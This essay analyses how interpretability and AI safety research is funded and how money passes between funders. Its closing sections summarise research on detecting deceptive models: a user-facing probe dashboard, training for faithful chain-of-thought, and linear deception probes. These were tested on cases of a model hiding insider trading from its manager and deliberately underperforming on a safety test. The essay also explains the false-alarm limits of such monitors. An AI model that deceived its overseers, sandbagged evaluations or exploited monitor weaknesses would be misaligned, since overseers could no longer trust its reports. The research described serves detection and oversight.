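so a score of 0 would appear as 50% and a score of 2 as 88%. A developer could then watch how the figure changes during a conversation, and whether the model's answers change with it. A similar display might help to reveal deception if, for example, a model gave worse answers whenever it represented its user as unable to check them. But the percentage would be only as good as the probe. Giving What We Can acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether this kind of progress was feasible.

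The grant counts as basic interpretability, because the main aim was to understand what networks represent and detecting deception was one possible benefit.

Open Philanthropy then gave the same group $1 million over two years. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* dates the award to January 2024, five months after Longview's. According to Open Philanthropy, the money was for research on how far language models form an internal picture of their user, and of themselves as separate agents. This is very close to the idea behind the dashboard, most likely because the professors described the same plans to both funders.

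On the public record, Longview's grant came first, but Open Philanthropy may already have been considering its own. A $1 million grant probably takes longer to investigate than a $110,000 grant, so the two investigations could easily have overlapped. Longview might have paid for a cluster to get the group started while the larger grant was pending, or Open Philanthropy might have waited to see what Longview did.

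The funders may well have talked to each other. Townsend saw references to a case where Longview and another funder agreed to support the same project and worked out the amounts together. Another funder also referred one of the public fund's grants to Longview, but he does not name the recipient, and nothing ties that grant to Harvard. Longview and Open Philanthropy also knew each other, since Open Philanthropy has given Longview millions of dollars in general support.

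The dates are imprecise. Longview was still completing the grant agreements for the August round when Giving What We Can published its report, so Harvard may have received the money only shortly before the Open Philanthropy award. Open Philanthropy may also have decided on its award before the date given.

Even if Longview did find the group independently, the effect on Harvard's budget is uncertain. Giving What We Can told donors that major funders would often react to the public fund's grants by giving less to the same organisations. Longview's grant may only have provided the extra $110,000 sooner than Open Philanthropy would have, or it may have had a much larger effect if the cluster and the first students helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give $1 million. Neither funder has published anything that shows which happened.

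The case is therefore modest evidence that Longview diversified. Longview appears to have funded the Harvard group before Open Philanthropy did, but the subject wasn't new, because Open Philanthropy had been funding academics to work on basic interpretability since 2022. Neither funder's announcement mentions earlier support for the group, but such announcements often leave out other donors, so an earlier grant is possible.

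Longview has published only a brief account of the research it funded. In its summary of the 2024 report, Longview writes that the researchers "investigated LLMs' beliefs and guardrails". Guardrails are limits that stop a model from answering harmful requests. The work on beliefs fits the original plan. Longview also notes that the Harvard grant received extra money, on its recommendation, from a partner or from its nuclear weapons fund. A partner is much more likely to have funded interpretability research, so Longview's total contribution was probably more than $110,000. Longview does not name the partner or the amount.

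### The public fund's other grants

The Harvard grant is the only one from the public fund that is clearly for interpretability.

| Round | Total | Interpretability | Other technical AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $175,000 | $0 | $70,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence |
| August 2023 | $562,000 | $110,000 to Harvard | $220,000 to METR |
| Rest of 2023 | $170,000 | $0 | $100,000 to FAR.AI |
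| 2024 | $1,293,000 | $0 | None |
| 2025 | About $1.5 million | None apparent | Evaluations of AI capabilities, among other research |

The remaining 2023 grants are presumably from the December round, because they appear among the year's grants but not in the August report. FAR.AI's grant was for technical research, which Longview says found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI. Researchers can find vulnerabilities by attacking a system without learning how it works inside, so the grant counts as "none of these". METR, then called ARC Evals, received a grant for evaluations, which belongs in the same class.

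In 2024 more than half the money went to six European civil society organisations helping to draft the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. The rest went to AI policy, biosecurity and nuclear policy. The 2025 figure in the table is the amount that 2,171 donors contributed that year. Longview made six grants in 2025. It says its research funding went to groups studying what AI systems can do, how they might accelerate biological misuse, and what rapid AI progress would mean for society, none of which suggests interpretability work.

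Longview says the fund has granted more than $3.5 million in total, so the Harvard grant is about 3% of that. The grants in the table add up to roughly $3.7 million, so another large interpretability grant is unlikely to be missing from the reports.

The fund's design partly explains this low share. A civil society group that helps write AI rules can point to 2,000 small donors as proof that no company or billionaire controls it. An interpretability lab needs such proof less, because other researchers can check its results directly. Its work is also harder to explain to the public than a plan to advise lawmakers. Longview could have thought highly of interpretability and still paid for it mostly through donors or a private fund.

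### The Frontier AI Fund and the reason for privacy

The public fund's $3.5 million is also only about 2% of the money Longview directed between 2018 and 2025. Longview directed about $100 million between 2018 and 2024 and over $70 million in 2025, according to its spring 2026 job advertisement, *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*. The public fund's grants are a poor guide to the rest because the sample is so small and because Longview picked grants that suited a public fund.

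The Frontier AI Fund, Longview's private fund for AI, is much larger. It had raised about $9 million by the middle of 2025 and $20 million by September. By then it had paid out $11.1 million to 18 recipients, an average of about $617,000 each. Longview doesn't name the recipients but describes their work as "research, engineering, field-building, communications, and advocacy". A later version of the fund's web page omits the $20 million and $11.1 million totals.

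"Research" could include a lot of interpretability work or none. If one of the 18 organisations was an interpretability group with an average grant, it received more than five times as much as Longview's public fund gave Harvard. If four were, each with an average grant, interpretability got over a fifth of the money. Longview offers its report on the fund's grants to people considering a donation of more than $100,000, so outside researchers generally can't find out how much went to interpretability.

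Longview says that sending reports only to donors allows its private funds to support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". For example, an organisation that protects AI companies from spies may not want to reveal its plans, and an advocacy group may not want opponents to know its budget. Privacy might also make it easier to back a risky idea, because the funder won't face public ridicule if the idea fails.

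The argument is weaker for most interpretability research. Academics usually publish their results and name their funders, and a study of how a model represents its user contains little that needs to be kept secret. Longview could presumably disclose such grants without exposing the sensitive ones. It might still prefer a single rule for the whole fund, since publishing a partial list would encourage people to guess at the rest.

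Townsend, an evaluator with special access, saw the reasoning behind only six of Longview's past grants or investigations, and some of it was incomplete. He agreed not to publish the details and came away with a good impression of Longview's methods. His evaluation can help a donor judge whether Longview is careful, but it doesn't show how much Longview has spent on interpretability.

### Other clues to Longview's interests

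Longview's stated priorities give some indirect evidence about its interest in interpretability. For 2025 it highlighted American policy advocacy, digital sentience (the question of whether AI systems could have experiences) and hardware-enabled mechanisms in AI chips. Longview Philanthropy's *About* lists ten people in its AI grantmaking team. Those with a stated speciality work on digital minds, AI security, the verification of computing use, or policy, and none names interpretability. But several list no speciality, and the general AI grantmakers could be handling it.

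One staff member, Aidan O'Gara, did specialize in technical safety research, according to an older version of the public fund's page reproduced by Granted AI. By June 2026 O'Gara was helping to run the grants for American AI policy, according to Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, an advertisement for up to three more people to work on that subject. A single change of role is weak evidence, but it fits the other signs that policy was growing faster than technical research.

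Digital sentience is the area most likely to include interpretability work under another name. Researchers might examine a model's internal activity to investigate whether it has anything like a self, much as Wattenberg and Viégas proposed. Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages Longview's private Digital Sentience Fund, gave a rough breakdown of recent spending in a comment under Longview's November 2025 appeal for donations. About 40% went to research, and perhaps a quarter of that research concerned the role of AI minds in society, which leaves about 30% of the total for research on understanding AI minds. Some of that research will be philosophy, and some will rely on what models write about themselves. The rest could be basic interpretability of a kind that Open Philanthropy did not list in its 2025 call, but nobody outside Longview can check this without a list of grants.

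Longview's choices matter more as it grows. In spring 2026 it aimed to direct about $200 million that year and expected to become the second-largest funder of AI safety. More donors won't necessarily bring more variety, because Longview protects its independence by not letting them direct its evaluations or choose its focus areas. Donors can decline a recommendation, but those who give to a pooled fund all rely on the same staff.

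Longview is closing the public fund. It promised to include donations received by 30 September 2026 in a last round of grants and to publish a final report later that year. After that, outsiders will learn whether Longview funds interpretability mainly from announcements by the researchers who receive the money.

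## Shared grantees and money passed between funders

Longview's grant to the Harvard group is one of several cases in which a smaller funder seems to have given money first. Timaeus and FAR.AI both relied on smaller funders before Open Philanthropy gave them millions of dollars, and a few modest stipends paid for some of the earliest work on SAEs. But the funders also give money to each other, and many of the people who choose grants know or advise the people who receive them.

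### How Timaeus grew

Timaeus began in 2023 as a plan for six months of research on developmental interpretability, its name for the study of structure in training. Its first funding came through Manifund, a charity that gives experts, called regrantors, budgets to spend on projects they think promising. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, counts $143,200 from four regrantors.

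The grant was risky. The researchers hoped that important structures form during phase transitions, which are sudden changes in training. When Timaeus launched publicly that October, it said the strongest criticism it knew of was that phase transitions exist, but nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment research. The first grant would succeed if it helped the researchers find out whether the idea was worth pursuing.

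The table shows Timaeus's later funding alongside that of FAR.AI, a larger and older organization. Matching pledges make up most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money and some of its 2026 money.

| Year | Timaeus, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Timaeus, from Open Philanthropy | FAR.AI, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | FAR.AI, from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
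| 2022 | Not yet founded | Not yet founded | $524,000 | No figure |
| 2023 | $455,000 | None known | $3,555,000 | No figure |
| 2024 | $343,000 | None known | $383,000 | $15.5 million, including $12 million to regrant |
| 2025 | $276,000 | About $3.5 million | $919,000 | $35.3 million, mostly over three years |
| 2026 | $829,000 | Up to $160 million, to its successor | $875,000 | No figure |

Open Philanthropy's $1,557,000 grant to Timaeus was more than five times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation. A second grant of about $2 million came the same year, according to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). Manifund's regrantors funded Timaeus first, Open Philanthropy gave the most, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund was the largest known supporter in the year or more between their grants.

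At its launch, Timaeus planned to seek $1–5 million in the spring of 2024 if the research went well. It may not have asked for a large grant any earlier, so the gap doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy had turned it down.

The smaller donors could not have paid for the growth themselves. In 2024 Timaeus asked for $670,000 on Manifund's website to apply its methods to practical safety problems, such as detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). It received $80,680, about an eighth of the target. In the final update to *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus credits UK AISI, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with providing the rest of the funding it needed to continue.

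In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit whose founders came from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team. Coefficient Giving then committed $108 million to Resolution, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the two organizations first spoke, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

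Manifund has used this history to argue that early donors deserve more credit. It treats the grants as if they were investments in a company and attributes 20% of Resolution's funding to Timaeus:

(0.20 × $160,000,000) ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

The bottom figure is what Timaeus raised in 2023. By this formula, each early dollar "returned" $53. The 20% is a guess, and at 5% the answer would be $13. A deeper problem for anyone interested in variety is that the formula counts a later grant from Coefficient as profit. A donor who wanted a high score would mirror Coefficient in advance by looking for applicants it was likely to fund in a few years, and would get no credit for supporting good research that Coefficient never funded.

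Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said its first grant let the team start months sooner. He was also "pretty sure" the grant helped Timaeus win money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because other funders could see who had backed the work and why. Richardson, of Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have found the later money anyway.

### FAR.AI and Apollo Research

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began recommending grants to FAR.AI in the year FAR.AI was founded, and the total had passed $4 million by the end of 2023. The 2025 grants alone therefore understate its role relative to Open Philanthropy's. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years, or about $9.6 million a year, according to the grant text copied in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made a single recommendation of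 $919,000 that year.

Open Philanthropy's role before 2024 is less clear, though it may have made smaller grants. In April 2024 it gave $1.8 million for events and outreach, according to its *FAR AI — AI Field Building*. It gave another $1.7 million that year for FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley. So the Survival and Flourishing Fund was an early and important funder, but perhaps not the first, and Open Philanthropy has given far more in total.

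FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), is consistent with the size of the September grant. In it, FAR.AI thanks Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and a Washington research centre. Longview's public fund gave FAR.AI $100,000 in 2023, so all five funders compared here have now supported it.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also gave FAR.AI $6.65 million for events and outreach in April 2025, bringing its grants that year to $35.3 million. The other funders almost certainly supplied only a small part of FAR.AI's total. FAR.AI says its diverse base of support helps to protect its independence. However, it could lose any of the smaller funders and carry on much as before, while losing Coefficient would probably force large cuts.

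None of this can be counted as interpretability funding. The September grant pays for a larger technical team, a governance team and fellowships, and FAR.AI's researchers also work on robustness and other safety problems.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $643,000 for Apollo Research in the second half of 2023, $251,000 in 2024, nothing in 2025, and $315,000 in 2026. The latest grant is for "AI scheming and governance work", and its description, like that of the AI Safety Fund's grant for a monitor, doesn't mention interpretability. Open Philanthropy may also have supported Apollo early on, so it's unclear from these grants which funder was first or gave the most.

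### Stipends for early work on sparse autoencoders

The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations and mostly pays individuals to do research or train for it. It gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, or about $160,000. Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, whom the fund also supported, were part of a team that used SAEs to find interpretable features in language models in 2023. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues note in the fund's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024 that the work closely resembled research Anthropic published at about the same time.

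In October 2023 the fund made small awards of $40,000 to Smith, $35,923 to Cunningham and $7,929 to Aidan Ewart, who worked part-time on interpreting language models. Smith's earlier stipend was for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers. So the fund was backing Smith more than it was picking SAEs as a winning method, and its support lasted long enough for Smith to move on to a better idea, which is harder to do with a grant tied to one project.

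Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, thought the SAE work by Anthropic and independent researchers was among 2023's most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability. A senior safety researcher who read a draft objected that only Anthropic's version gave strong enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found that plausible but not fully convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to judge. If the objection is right, the stipends helped train people but may have done little to speed up the method's development, because Anthropic was about to publish anyway. Zhang believed Anthropic later hired some of the SAE researchers the fund had supported.

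These stipends were part of at least $1.2 million in that report for grants with interpretability as a stated purpose, about a fifth of the $6.29 million recommended. Some of the money was for beginners to learn the field, but the share was still several times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables show for any year.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund then raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability because other funders and employers had become interested, and because it wanted to encourage work on other ideas. They describe the change as mild to moderate. This is the clearest case in these histories of a funder pulling back from a subject because it had become popular.

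In July 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, its first funding, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who later released a widely used library for working with SAEs, according to *Regranting in 2026*. The following year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made its grant to Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia.

Open Philanthropy sometimes helped to start a line of work that a smaller fund later supported. Monte MacDiarmid was among Open Philanthropy's 24 recipients in April 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund later gave MacDiarmid and Lisa Thiergart $40,000 to turn finished research on steering into academic papers. It also paid $42,460 for Bilal Chughtai to work on mechanistic interpretability with David Bau, whom Open Philanthropy had already funded.

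### Money from one funder to another

A list of donors can exaggerate how many independent sources a field has, because some of them are spending the same people's money.

| From | To | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Longview | $15,961,273 in October 2024; $4,020,258 in another grant | General support |
| Tallinn | Longview | $1,372,000 in 2022–2024 | Mostly general support |
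| Open Philanthropy | FAR.AI | $12 million in June 2024 | Grants to other researchers |
| Tallinn | Long-Term Future Fund | $2,109,000 in 2021–2023 | General support |
| Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn | AI Safety Fund | No figure | A pool shared with four AI companies |
| Schmidt Sciences | The Alignment Project | No figure | A pool shared with governments and companies |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Recipients chosen through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million in 2026 | Mostly general support |

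Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to Longview, worth about $22 million. One, for $595,426, was for sharing information about effective giving. Most of the rest was general support, which helps pay for Longview's staff and offices. The money Longview directs to grantees comes mainly from its clients, so funding Longview's operations doesn't let Open Philanthropy choose where that money goes. But falling out with such a large supporter would be costly for Longview, and its advisers have an obvious reason to keep up with what Open Philanthropy thinks.

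FAR.AI, by contrast, picks the grantees for its $12 million itself. The grant text in Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* gives the purpose only as advancing technical AI safety research. This arrangement could support people Open Philanthropy's staff would have missed, but FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by established experts because it lacks the staff to evaluate more. Of the four grants it lists, three are for work on robustness and security, and the fourth is for Nicholas Tomlin's project on superhuman game-players.

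The Long-Term Future Fund has received money from both Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy offered to match donations to the fund at two to one, and donors used up the whole offer. So although the fund chose the SAE researchers, Open Philanthropy may have paid for part of their stipends.

Schmidt Sciences shares decisions with its partners in the Alignment Project more than it shares money. According to Schmidt Sciences (2025), the partners planned to direct up to $20 million in total and up to $1.3 million per project. By the time UK AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI selected the projects.

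### Moskovitz joins Tallinn

The largest and newest transfer is in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, whose results have now been published. Tallinn is no longer the only donor, and many of the grants come jointly from him and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. The fund expects to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its forecast for the round, and Moskovitz's share of the listed grants adds up to about $29 million.

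The split between funders varies a lot by grantee. Moskovitz supplies $771,000 of FAR.AI's $875,000 and $306,000 of Apollo's $315,000, but only $144,000 of Timaeus's $829,000. Simplex, which works only on interpretability, gets $647,000, including $397,000 from Moskovitz. That is nearly nine times its 2024 recommendation, but only about 1% of the round.

The fund's grants to agent foundations suggest that it has not become a branch of Coefficient. Moskovitz is paying about $800,000 of the $910,000 granted to AFFINE's technical research, Sam Eisenstat and James Payor. Through the S-process, he has probably let evaluators who disagree with Coefficient's staff decide where some of his money goes.

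The arrangement lets a wider range of people direct Moskovitz's money, but also makes the field more dependent on it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to give groups a separate source of money in case Coefficient lost interest. Now nearly half of the fund's money could disappear along with Coefficient's if Moskovitz's fortune shrank or he lost interest in AI safety.

### Mentors, landlords and board members

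Evan Hubinger, a Manifund regrantor, mentored Hoogland at MATS, then helped fund Timaeus and later became an adviser to it. Richardson regards this as a strength. Donors could see that Hubinger was a respected researcher, but only Hubinger knew how good Hoogland was, and regranting used that knowledge.

Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, also supported Timaeus's 2024 appeal. He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally about once a month and that Hoogland worked from FAR.Labs, so FAR.AI might earn a little rent if Timaeus grew. He praised the team and its "distinctive research vision", but said that he hadn't evaluated the research in depth and that elegant theories of this kind had often explained less than people hoped. Manifund accepted the donation and said it was happy for people with conflicts of interest to recommend grants if they declared them.

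Open Philanthropy also pays for FAR.Labs, where Hoogland had a desk, and has supported MATS, where Hoogland trained. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports MATS too. Cunningham's October 2023 stipend was for finishing a paper at MATS. Oliver Habryka helped decide the Long-Term Future Fund's grants in this period and has been a speculator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A researcher who did well at MATS could therefore become known to several funders within a few months without applying to any of them.

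Schmidt Sciences draws on a more academic circle. Zico Kolter, one of its first safety grantees, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, as does Yoshua Bengio, whose research Schmidt Sciences has also supported. The Alignment Project's first 60 winners included Bengio's nonprofit LawZero and a Stanford project co-led by Surya Ganguli, a Schmidt Sciences fellow. Part of a new pool of money, with new partners, therefore went to people one of the partners already knew. This doesn't show favouritism, since more than 800 people or groups applied, and expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the finalists. Well-known scientists also win grants and get invited to advisory boards for much the same reasons.

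The interpretability researcher Peter Hase joined Schmidt Sciences as a grantmaker in June 2026. With his background, he can judge technical proposals while relying less on outside reviewers, who often work for the field's best-known groups. He could also bring the field's current preferences with him. If he helped choose the interpretability pilot's awards, they may give some indication of how his background affects funding decisions.

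Resolution has almost no separation between funder and grantee. The nonprofit brings together Timaeus's staff and some members of UK AISI's alignment team. That team ran the Alignment Project, and UK AISI helped fund Timaeus. Coefficient is Resolution's only donor for now. Resolution will also have a small budget for grants to others, so its researchers will choose who receives some of Coefficient's money.

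### Scouts for a larger funder, or one network?

One interpretation of these histories is that small funders take a chance on people with no track record, and a larger funder then scales up the ones who do well. Timaeus fits this best, since it had published results and a functioning team by the time Open Philanthropy funded it. Another interpretation is that the same network of advisers would have led every funder to Hoogland eventually, and the small ones just processed their grants faster.

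The two are compatible, and both seem to be true of Timaeus. Hubinger found the project early because he was in the network. The small funders mainly changed the timing. More than a year of salaries is worth a lot to a new organisation, and Timaeus might have broken up without it. But there is little sign that the small funders found someone Open Philanthropy's contacts would have missed.

A better test would be a researcher unknown in these circles who got a small grant and later a big one. None of the histories here clearly starts that way. Smith comes closest, because the Long-Term Future Fund supported Smith for two years without insisting on a fashionable project, but some of the SAE researchers apparently went on to jobs at Anthropic rather than larger grants. It would also help to know how many early grants failed. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out 141 grants in eleven months, and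 Timaeus gets attention partly because it did so well. If one grant in 50 leads to something that large funders want, small funders are useful for finding candidates, but getting a small grant is a poor predictor of getting a large one.

Several funders have tried to avoid duplicating Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund began distancing itself from Open Philanthropy in August 2023, to increase the diversity of perspectives and make funders and grantees more independent. Manifund encourages its regrantors to look for projects that Open Philanthropy has misjudged or can't fund for reasons such as its reputation. It is less keen on organisations that have already raised over $1 million, because Open Philanthropy should find them easily. After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published a list of recommendations, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process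 Round* (2025), so that other donors could pay for work beyond what Tallinn was funding.

Funders' attempts to avoid overlap can hurt applicants. In one article, Manifund complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay so it can save its own money. A commenter on the article recalled that evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient to do so. An applicant can therefore lose the smaller grant, then wait six months for Coefficient's decision or be rejected.

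The commenter suggested that the larger funder repay the smaller one. If a small fund gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gave it $500,000, the first $50,000 would go back to the small fund. Small funders would then have a reason to move quickly on the projects they now leave to Coefficient. They would also have a reason to prefer those projects to ones Coefficient will never want, since they would get their money back only if Coefficient funded the project too. Researchers like Hoogland could start work sooner, but someone with an idea that Coefficient dislikes might find even fewer people willing to pay for it.

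## What the funded research produced, and how the field itself changed

Small funders supported Timaeus for more than a year before Open Philanthropy did, so Timaeus's papers are a good place to look for research that other funders made possible. Its main tool is the local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex a network's solution is at a given point in training. Unlike a probe, which looks for something its designers chose in advance, the coefficient can show that something has changed inside a network before anyone knows what.

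### How Timaeus measures structure in training

Training lowers a network's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are. The loss is like the height of a landscape that has one horizontal direction for every weight. Some low points are narrow pits, where almost any change to the weights makes the predictions worse, while others are broad basins, where many changes make hardly any difference. A network in a broad basin depends on precise values for relatively few combinations of its weights, so it is simpler than its size suggests.

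The coefficient puts a number on this:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n

n is the number of training examples, L(w) is the network's average loss on them with weights w, and w* is the set of weights that training reached. To get E[L(w)], researchers randomly sample many sets of weights near w* and average their losses. β controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss. The logarithm is natural.

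Suppose n is 1,000,000 and the sampled networks have an average loss 0.002 higher than the original's. Log n is about 13.8, so nβ is about 72,400, and the coefficient is about 145.

A network with a coefficient of 145 is as complex, in this sense, as an ordinary statistical model with 290 parameters, even if the network has millions of weights. Each direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance from the minimum adds ½ to the coefficient, so an ordinary model with d parameters, all of which matter, has a coefficient of d/2. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power, which is flatter near the minimum, adds ¼, and a perfectly flat direction adds nothing.

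The theory comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, and it also explains why Timaeus expected sudden changes. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the smallest value of nL + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss and λ is the coefficient. For example, a complex solution might have a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one's but a coefficient 100 higher. With a million examples, the lower loss subtracts 1,000 from the complex solution's total and the higher coefficient adds about 1,380, so the simple solution is preferred. With two million, the figures are 2,000 and about 1,450, so the complex one is preferred. But engineers train networks through small adjustments that reduce the loss, not by Bayesian updating, so a real network may not switch when the formula predicts.

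Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues looked for such changes in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025). They trained a two-layer language model with about three million weights for 50,000 steps and estimated the coefficient along the way. They then divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient's curve levelled off, which were at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps.

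They then checked what the model was learning in each stage. It first learned which words tend to follow which, then longer common phrases. In the third and fourth stages it built the two halves of a circuit that continues repeated patterns: if "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. The coefficient dipped slightly while the first half was forming, so new structure doesn't always raise it.

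The match between the stages and the model's abilities is encouraging, but the network was tiny, and the researchers called this kind of evidence suggestive. The coefficient also couldn't identify the circuit, so they needed more familiar interpretability methods to do that.

Most interpretability grants at the time funded different research. The development of internal structure was a minor subject in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, but Timaeus had already built a programme around it. It is still unclear whether the programme will help with safety, since nobody has shown that developers can use a change in the coefficient as a warning that a model is, for example, learning to deceive.

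### The dashboard that Longview helped to fund

Longview's grant to Wattenberg and Viégas at Harvard also led to a version of the dashboard the two professors had hoped for. Yida Chen and colleagues from their group built it and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained probes on Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, to read its internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class. A panel beside the chat window displayed these estimates and let users change them. Changing an estimate steered the model's answers, so users could see whether its advice differed for someone richer or older.

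Nineteen people tried the prototype in a study, and its display helped some of them notice biased answers. The prototype didn't include the more ambitious parts of the plan, which were to show how the model represented itself and whether it was deceiving anyone.

When Schmidt Sciences opened its pilot in 2026, it listed a dashboard of model truthfulness among the possible applications. Longview had funded a group's work on a very similar idea more than two and a half years earlier. But Open Philanthropy soon gave that group far more money, so Longview can't take sole credit for the group's dashboard.

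### Papers on written reasoning

Most of the interpretability-related projects Schmidt Sciences has announced are about chain-of-thought faithfulness. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tried to train models so that their stated reasoning better reflected what influenced their answers. They thank Schmidt Sciences and Tinker, the commercial service on which they trained the models.

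The researchers began with multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, and added a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". They ran the model with and without the cue to see whether its answer changed. A second model, the simulator, then used the first model's written reasoning to predict what it would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to make the cue's influence explicit, and the researchers trained the model on the successful rewrites. This training allowed the model to keep following the cue as long as its reasoning disclosed the cue's influence.

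Accuracy would be a misleading way to score this. The cues that Hase and Potts held back for testing changed the answers of their main model, gpt-oss-120b, to one set of general-knowledge questions only 16% of the time, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 84% of the time. They used this score instead:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

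The lazy monitor scores zero, while one that catches 40% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 60%. Training raised the score by about 35 points. In one comparison, the method gained 27 points, while an earlier method that also rewrote reasoning gained 5. Rewriting was about five times as efficient as trial and error alone.

Predictions improved by only 2 points when the researchers replaced the cues with ordinary variations on a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The training also failed to carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. A model may have learned to report a certain kind of influence, which is useful but falls well short of reporting its reasoning faithfully in general. Because the researchers never looked at internal activity, they could show that the reasoning helped to predict answers but not that it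 described how the model produced them.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, appears to have been the first to support research on written reasoning. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* acknowledges one of its alignment grants and came out in February 2025, before Schmidt Sciences had chosen its projects on inference-time compute. The grant was labelled only "AI Alignment", however, and may not have been meant for this subject. The paper's method removes the content of a reasoning step from the model itself and tests whether the answer changes. Deleting the step only from the text is a weaker test, because a model that still has the relevant fact in its weights can use it without writing it down.

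Some of Coefficient's grantees disagree with researchers funded by Schmidt Sciences about what to measure when studying a model's written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), whose acknowledgements list Coefficient Giving and the US National Science Foundation, argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. Its reason is that a written explanation always leaves something out, and an omission isn't the same as a false account. Hase and Potts, whose work Schmidt Sciences helped to fund, instead rewarded a model for mentioning the cues that had changed its answers.

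Acknowledgements are a poor guide to what a grant achieved. The paper on unlearning also lists the Israel Science Foundation, an Azrieli Foundation fellowship and the European Research Council, but not how much each contributed. Any of them might have been enough on its own. Nobody can observe what the researchers would have done without Open Philanthropy's grant, or what Hase and Potts would have done without theirs.

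Fewer results are available on model internals. Only two of the 2025 outputs that Schmidt Sciences highlights on its website are labelled as part of its trustworthy AI programme. One is dated 18 March 2025, five weeks after the first awards became public, so the research had probably begun before then. The interpretability pilot is too new to have produced papers.

Hase has since become a grantmaker at Schmidt Sciences. His paper appeared about a month before the pilot opened, and the pilot's scope includes projects that train models to be easier to monitor. The foundation presumably knew about the work, since it had helped fund it.

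### How well do deception probes work?

The pilot depends on supervised probing, a more direct method. Schmidt Sciences says this is currently the best way to detect deceptive behaviour, but that no universal detector exists yet.

A deception probe is an ordinary linear probe, and most of the difficulty is in its training examples. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of examples that differed only in whether the model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, was told to be honest or to deceive while processing a statement. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity in both conditions and fitted a linear boundary between the two sets of recordings. They also tried a second training set of short role-playing scenes.

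The researchers then tested the probes on situations unlike the training examples. In one, the model plays a stock trader that acts on an illegal tip and hides this from its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety test. The probes separated deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary chats would trigger an alarm, the best probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

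If deception is rare, even an accurate probe will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 answers in a million are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. A company could send flagged answers to a slower, more accurate check, but it couldn't punish or retrain the model based on the probe alone. Apollo's researchers judged their probes promising but not good enough to be a robust defence.

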